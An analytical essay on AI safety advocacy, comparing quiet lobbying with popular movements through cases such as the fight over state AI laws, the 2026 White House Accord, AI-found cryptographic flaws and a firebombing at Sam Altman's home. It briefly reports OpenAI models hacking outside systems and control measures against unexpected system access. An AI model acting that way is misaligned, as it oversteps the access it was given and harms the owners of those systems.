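In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill with a short passage that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the passage was there. Large technology companies and investors wanted the ban on enforcement, and attaching it to a bill that Republicans felt they had to pass was quiet lawmaking on their behalf.

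The proposed ban on state AI laws lost support once it drew public attention. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-protection groups wrote public letters against it. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, tied it to federal money for broadband so that it would qualify for a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

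The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost. AI safety groups were among many who lobbied against the ban, but senators probably paid more attention to governors of their own party. Those governors had authority and chose to work in public, so they do not fit the usual contrast between insiders and campaigners.

Opponents of such a ban have to defeat every attempt to pass it. Supporters tried and failed to attach one to the annual defense bill later in 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House plan for Congress would also override those laws, but AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed the plan as a proposal in July 2026 in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

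California's SB 53 is one of the state laws at stake. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, had first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, which became a national controversy in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, a group of Hollywood actors supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on their report. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

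SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

The passage of SB 53 after SB 1047 failed is weaker evidence for quiet work than it seems. Newsom called in the experts behind SB 53 because of the public fight over SB 1047, and their version demanded much less. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year, and SB 53 requires neither.

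### One adviser or 140 lawmakers

The co-founder of CeSIA, which does about 70 percent of its work out of public view, has described how insiders operate in Paris, Brussels and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He began as an outsider and used what he calls the "bazooka", delivering a prepared message regardless of what the official needed. He now prefers to be a "useful assistant" who finds out what an official is working on that month, then sends a short note about it or introduces someone worth meeting. Weeks or months later, once they trust each other, the official may call with a question about the risks the co-founder cares about.

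One of his techniques is to show officials that another government document already contains the wording he wants, so they can adopt it without political risk. He also helped prepare an OECD questionnaire on which AI companies report their safety practices. He writes that his side made sure it included questions about whistleblower protection and the level of risk at which a model becomes unacceptable. The questionnaire is public and includes such questions, but the evidence that he was responsible for them is his own account, and the people who could confirm it also tend to be discreet.

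He chose this method because he thinks only two or three people in the French executive matter for AI policy. They know each other, so an adviser who annoys one may lose access to all of them. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a failed meeting with one does little harm. He concedes that access to the executive depends on who holds office and may end with an election. In several international forums over about 18 months, he found that the American position stopped progress whatever the advisers did.

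ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbies legislators. Leticia García Martínez, who led many of its meetings, reported briefing more than 70 British lawmakers by the spring of 2025 and later more than 140, which is at most about a tenth of the members of the two houses at Westminster. The group's approach suits Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and ordinary members can sometimes force the government to act.

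ControlAI briefs lawmakers privately and asks them to sign a public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national security and that Britain needs binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including some who had probably never discussed the subject before. The government had promised binding rules in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

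CeSIA's co-founder doubts that many signatories can act, since people with real power generally can't sign statements. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to CeSIA's method. The co-founder judges his work partly by how often official documents adopt his recommendations, but Alfour points out that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so frequent adoption may mean that officials have influenced the adviser. Each organization counts what its own method produces, and neither count measures whether AI has become safer.

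### Money and opinion

Both groups are small compared with the industry. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. It aimed to elect candidates who favor rapid AI development and defeat those who don't. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. American law lets such funds spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. But the industry is not united, and in February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

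Election spending is public, but it also affects private meetings, because a legislator who may face a million dollars of hostile advertising has a reason to listen. The spending doesn't always work. CeSIA's co-founder wrote that a $200 million fund in the 2026 midterm elections could achieve nothing because voters did not want data centers near their homes.

Polls suggest the public would support more caution. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72 percent of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. It also cites Ipsos data showing that people around the world increasingly doubt whether AI companies behave ethically. An organizer at PauseAI US told Transformer that most Americans would like a pause in the race to build human-level AI, though he campaigns for such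 a pause himself.

These answers are weak evidence of how people will vote, and support for AI rules may shrink once people hear what the rules would cost, as happened with climate action. One of the main disputes among AI safety advocates is whether a popular movement could turn this worry into political pressure without dividing the public along party lines.

Insiders use polls too. CeSIA commissioned one in France in which supporters of international "red lines" for AI outnumbered opponents nine to one. CeSIA's co-founder finds the poll useful mainly because he can show it to a minister's adviser as evidence that a measure is politically safe.

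### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The one-page text asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by outsiders and supervision by independent directors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

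Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, got the idea for the pledge while talking with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the companies' lunch with Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, notes that the pledge has no penalties or timeline, and that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder came to the lunch but their companies did not sign. The account of Zuckerberg's role rests on anonymous sources, though several of them gave it independently to two news organizations. Meta declined to comment to one of those organizations.

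The industry accord was a very pure case of quiet cooperation, in which the companies wrote most of their own obligations. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five of the six signatories had already promised outside testing three years earlier, in Biden's voluntary commitments.

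Deadlines followed on December 3, when officials met the six companies, which agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They are also to announce, by December 31, a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, since no date is set for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

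Several people could claim credit for the Accord. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, credited the president's leadership. Safety advocates had wanted outside audits at least since SB 1047, so an insider might see the auditor pledge as a late and weakened success. Campaigners can claim less. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down, but the Accord contains no such agreement. The timing suggests that accidents were the immediate cause. Basu describes the pact as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

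Unlike the Accord, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems is confidential. The framework supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, advocates welcomed the administration's efforts but asked Trump to publish the framework. The request is modest, and it shows that when policy is kept quiet, even people who like it can't tell whether it is any good.

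### Weaknesses in cryptography

The strongest recent case for discretion involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords secret. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each trying out models they had not yet released when their researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies privately told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

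Anthropic had been open about less dangerous results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes in detail how a model found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. There was a practical reason to keep the later findings secret, because a published method would help thieves and foreign spies before anyone could replace the weak systems.

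The silence couldn't last, however, because a very large number of people have to carry out the remedy. Banks, hospitals and software companies all have to replace their encryption with newer standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, called for an immediate move to the new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call.

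The announcement went badly. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on standards built for the quantum era, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. On the day of the NSA's urgent call, the government also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was while bitcoin plunged. The joint statement of December 5 was partly meant to calm things down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the administration's AI task force, linked the companies' conduct to their promises in the Accord. The companies' statement does not mention it, and responsible researchers reported flaws privately long before the Accord existed.

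In the same statement, the companies defended continuing such research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had argued in Fortune that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

The strength of her argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they are a few weeks behind, a pause would end the defenders' lead. If they are a year behind, a pause of some months would do less harm because the defenders already know which systems to replace, although it would interrupt testing of the replacements. The companies also have a commercial interest in continuing.

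OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A hospital deciding whether to hurry too has to trust them and the government, because the companies have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

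## The dispute over building a popular AI safety movement

By 2025 some AI safety advocates had concluded that private advice to officials would never be enough against an industry as rich as AI, and that they needed ordinary voters behind them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published that September, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht urged them and their funders to drop the idea. He objects to professionals setting out to create a movement, but not to citizens taking up the subject by themselves.

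He thinks a mass movement couldn't keep up with rapid changes in which policies are worth demanding, and that its members couldn't tell whether they were making progress. He also expects more popular causes to take the movement over, politicians to dismiss it as manufactured, and opponents to hold its worst behavior against moderate experts.

### The protests so far

The movement is still small. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has organized in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 in total. In early 2026 it held what they call the largest AI safety protest until then, with 300 people in London.

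In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race march gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did. Anthropic said in 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. That is close to the protesters' demand, but nobody has shown that protest prompted the statement.

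A few people went on hunger strike in 2025. Michaël Trazzi, who later organized the San Francisco march, spent a week on strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and others went on strike in the Bay Area and India. Climate hunger strikers have usually made demands of governments, but these strikers directed theirs at AI companies. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, while someone who comes back every day does. Feinberg and colleagues found that actions lose support when they hurt or obstruct other people. A hunger strike harms only the striker, so it may avoid that loss.

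Most of the groups, including PauseAI, forbid or avoid breaking the law. Stop AI is more confrontational, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to Extinction Rebellion's. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior Stop AI member reportedly made. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

The campaigners also do insider work. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a conference for pause advocates that combined sign-making and a protest with training in lobbying and meetings with representatives.

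### Demands that go out of date

Leicht's first worry is that good AI policy depends on details that keep shifting, such as how close Chinese models are to American ones and how much computing power companies use to train a model rather than to run it. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around a limit on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, would now be demanding something unworkable. People who joined for one demand tend to see a new one as a betrayal.

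Insiders also rely on simplifications. Experts and officials wrote into the EU AI Act a presumption that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Insiders have the advantage that the European Commission can revise this figure without a new act. Campaigners cannot quietly revise a slogan, as those working on GM crops and AIDS drugs found.

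PauseAI makes one broad demand, a pause, and leaves the details to others. Da Rui and Fournes say they would exchange the pause for a better tool, but that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of demands. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that the public should convey what a law is meant to achieve while experts and legislators work out the details.

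Leicht replies that vague support lets politicians choose an easy policy and claim to have met the demand. The White House Accord, which binds no company, is an example. But his argument weakens the case for Elmore's division of labor only if the experts are absent when the politicians choose.

Both sides also have trouble measuring progress. Leicht compares AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. No such count exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Some apparent wins may do harm, as when a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps using them internally. Yet insiders have no better measure, as the tallies kept by CeSIA and ControlAI show. A visible measure can also mislead. The movement against nuclear testing shrank after the 1963 treaty dealt with fallout, although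 the arms race continued.

### Whether other causes would take over

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract enough people for a movement on their own. He expects people to join because of jobs, the environment, inequality or dislike of technology companies, and eventually to set the movement's agenda. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, raised a similar worry with Transformer, citing data centers' water use as an example of a subject where the two camps can't agree on the facts.

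The best evidence on what draws people into the movement comes from a preregistered, randomized experiment that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The lab tested the effect of reading about eleven harms from AI on 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing they were to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The scores rank the harms against each other, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. If each person read about only one harm, each group had about 315 people, too few to distinguish harms with similar scores.

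Job loss was the harm people were most likely to mention unprompted, but it was one of the weaker motivators for action. Angry participants were more willing to act, while anxious ones were not. But the researchers didn't assign people to feel angry, so anger may be more common among people who already wanted to act.

An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction the weakest theme in every demographic group. But it ranked jobs and children as the strongest themes, so the two studies suggest different messages for campaigners to use instead. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI warfare caused the most concern in the Social Change Lab study and infers that it is the issue most likely to cause protest. The inference is doubtful, because that study found that people's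 level of worry often did not match their willingness to act.

In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab acknowledged that messages effective in a controlled setting may not bring people out in real life. It also planned an American version, and Americans may respond differently.

These results support Leicht's prediction about who would join. They also suggest that warnings about extinction work better in private briefings, such as ControlAI's, than in public campaigns. But reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This supports his opponents' case, because a campaign about a nearer danger could also make people worry about the more distant one.

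That is roughly the strategy of John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network and describes taking "side roads" to reach his destination. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group that started in early 2026, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, he expects their concerns to be left out.

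Some early evidence supports McCoy. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of billionaires, met two prominent writers on extinction risk in February 2026 and proposed a bill to halt the building of data centers. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes a clause in the bill that would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against "existential risks". A populist bill thus included the safety advocates' concern. But the bill may never pass, and if Sanders had to cut clauses to win votes, the one about extinction might go early.

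Leicht would rather support narrow groups that speak for people with a definite interest in AI, such as young people, workers or artists. His example is Encode, a youth organization that worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Such groups have had concrete successes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that a strike by 15,000 New York nurses secured AI safeguards in their contracts, and that the British government retreated from a plan to ease AI companies' use of copyrighted work after artists campaigned against it. But people worried about extinction want to restrict the development of more powerful models, and none of these successes does that.

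### Support that looks manufactured

Leicht thinks that building a movement could make politicians discount the worry about AI that already exists. A senator who receives 5,000 letters cares more about how many other voters share the writers' concern than about those 5,000 votes. If one worried voter in a hundred bothers to write, the letters represent 500,000 people, but if an organization found and coached the writers, they may represent hardly anyone else. Leicht believes the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because senators thought the opposition was real, and he notes that PauseAI's part in that opposition was tiny compared with that of Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster.

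Some Trump allies soon made the accusation he had predicted. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that, because effective altruists had helped found the group, some Trump allies had asked whether it was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests posing as a grassroots one.

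On June 2, despite the suspicion, Trump signed an order on reviewing advanced models. The reviews are voluntary, though, and nobody has shown that the letter influenced the order.

Critics can cite safety groups' own outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Bay Area gathering on how to talk to the public about AI catastrophe. One speaker, the former Anthropic engineer Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the field now needs communicators more than further research. An eight-week fellowship, whose fellows included Trazzi, trains video creators to spread the message.

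But most movements have organizers, and the British abolitionists also prompted people to write letters. Staying quiet offers little protection either, because Leicht himself says senior officials already track the funding of AI safety groups and dismiss much of their advice. The industry's own political funds are much larger. The important question is probably whether the people in the movement would still hold their views if the money stopped, but few politicians have time to find out.

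### Can insiders do without outsiders?

Elmore begins her case for public advocacy with the weak position of insiders. Many safety experts work for AI companies or need their permission to test models, and she fears this dependence makes them too willing to accept the industry's account of itself. She argues that outside pressure would help them, because a company facing an angry public has more reason to let evaluators test its models. She cites The Humane League's animal welfare campaigns as an example.

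Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, illustrated the point about dependence by saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something had gone wrong.

Her account fits the ozone talks, and PauseAI offers a smaller example. Da Rui and Fournes say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told their conference that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They were appealing for donations when they wrote this, and a politician might say such a thing to be polite.

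Elmore concedes that publicity could make AI a partisan issue. If Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents would start to reject it. She thinks politicians will divide over AI whatever advocates do. So far the divisions don't follow party lines closely. The Contentious Politics of AI Network notes that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, together proposed a Senate bill to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers.

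Social Change Lab holds that a movement needs several kinds of group. Cathy Rogers, a researcher there, told Transformer that some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others work on a single planning decision or buy shares to influence a company. She said this mixture works because all the groups want to slow global warming. She wasn't sure that people worried about extinction, copyright or jobs could agree on a comparable goal, which is close to Leicht's objection. The climate movement's record also doesn't prove that the mixture is enough, given the setbacks to American climate law in 2025.

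*Where is the AI safety movement?*, the lab's essay in Waging Nonviolence, lists five things that movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. In June 2025 the lab judged that AI had not yet had a triggering event and that people were more charmed by the technology than afraid of it.

### Radicals and moderates

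Leicht accepts that radical groups often help moderate ones, but says this happens only when the public can tell them apart. He thinks that is unlikely in AI safety, because most of the public knows neither the groups nor their arguments, and because protesters and policy experts may share funders.

This is a fair reading of the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, in which moderates gained support by contrast with radicals. But the participants always read about two separate organizations, so the experiments don't show what happens when people learn that both have the same donor. Leicht's conclusion that moderates would lose support goes beyond most of the evidence on the radical flank effect, in which they either gained support or neither gained nor lost it. A loss may be more likely when radicals turn violent.

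PauseAI is also hard to classify as radical because it uses lawful tactics to make a very large demand. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a radical agenda reduced support for the group that held it and did little to help its moderate allies. However, more than half of Americans supported a six-month pause in 2023 polls, so the demand may sound more extreme to officials than to voters.

This danger can affect an established organization quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. As Leicht would expect, the center had to distance itself from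 him, but it was able to do so.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Less than an hour later, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the suspect went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

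The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder. The Department of Justice alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he traveled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. The federal complaint cites writing about "our impending extinction". Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The allegations and his motives remain unproven.

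Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Many strangers on social media were delighted, and Transformer quotes people joking about the attack and asking how to contribute to bail. Those comments show that some people approve of the attack, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to post.

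Both Leicht's critics and supporters can cite the attack. People who fear that talk of extinction will drive someone to violence now have a possible example. Transformer counters that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organizing gives angry people a better outlet. If the allegations are true, though, contact with an organized, peaceful group did not stop the suspect.

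One attack is very weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. If they occur at random, seeing one in a year is compatible with an average of one every 40 years or one every two months. It also can't show whether warnings about AI caused the attack, since that would require knowing what Moreno-Gama would have done without them. Police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours, but they reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

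The attack also does not settle whether violence by one person harms moderate groups. The Humans First letter gathered its signatures the following month, and the White House Accord came that autumn, so officials did not abandon the subject. Without the attack, they might have done either more or less. A before-and-after survey like the one on Just Stop Oil could at least have measured the change in public opinion, but researchers would have had to start it before April 10.
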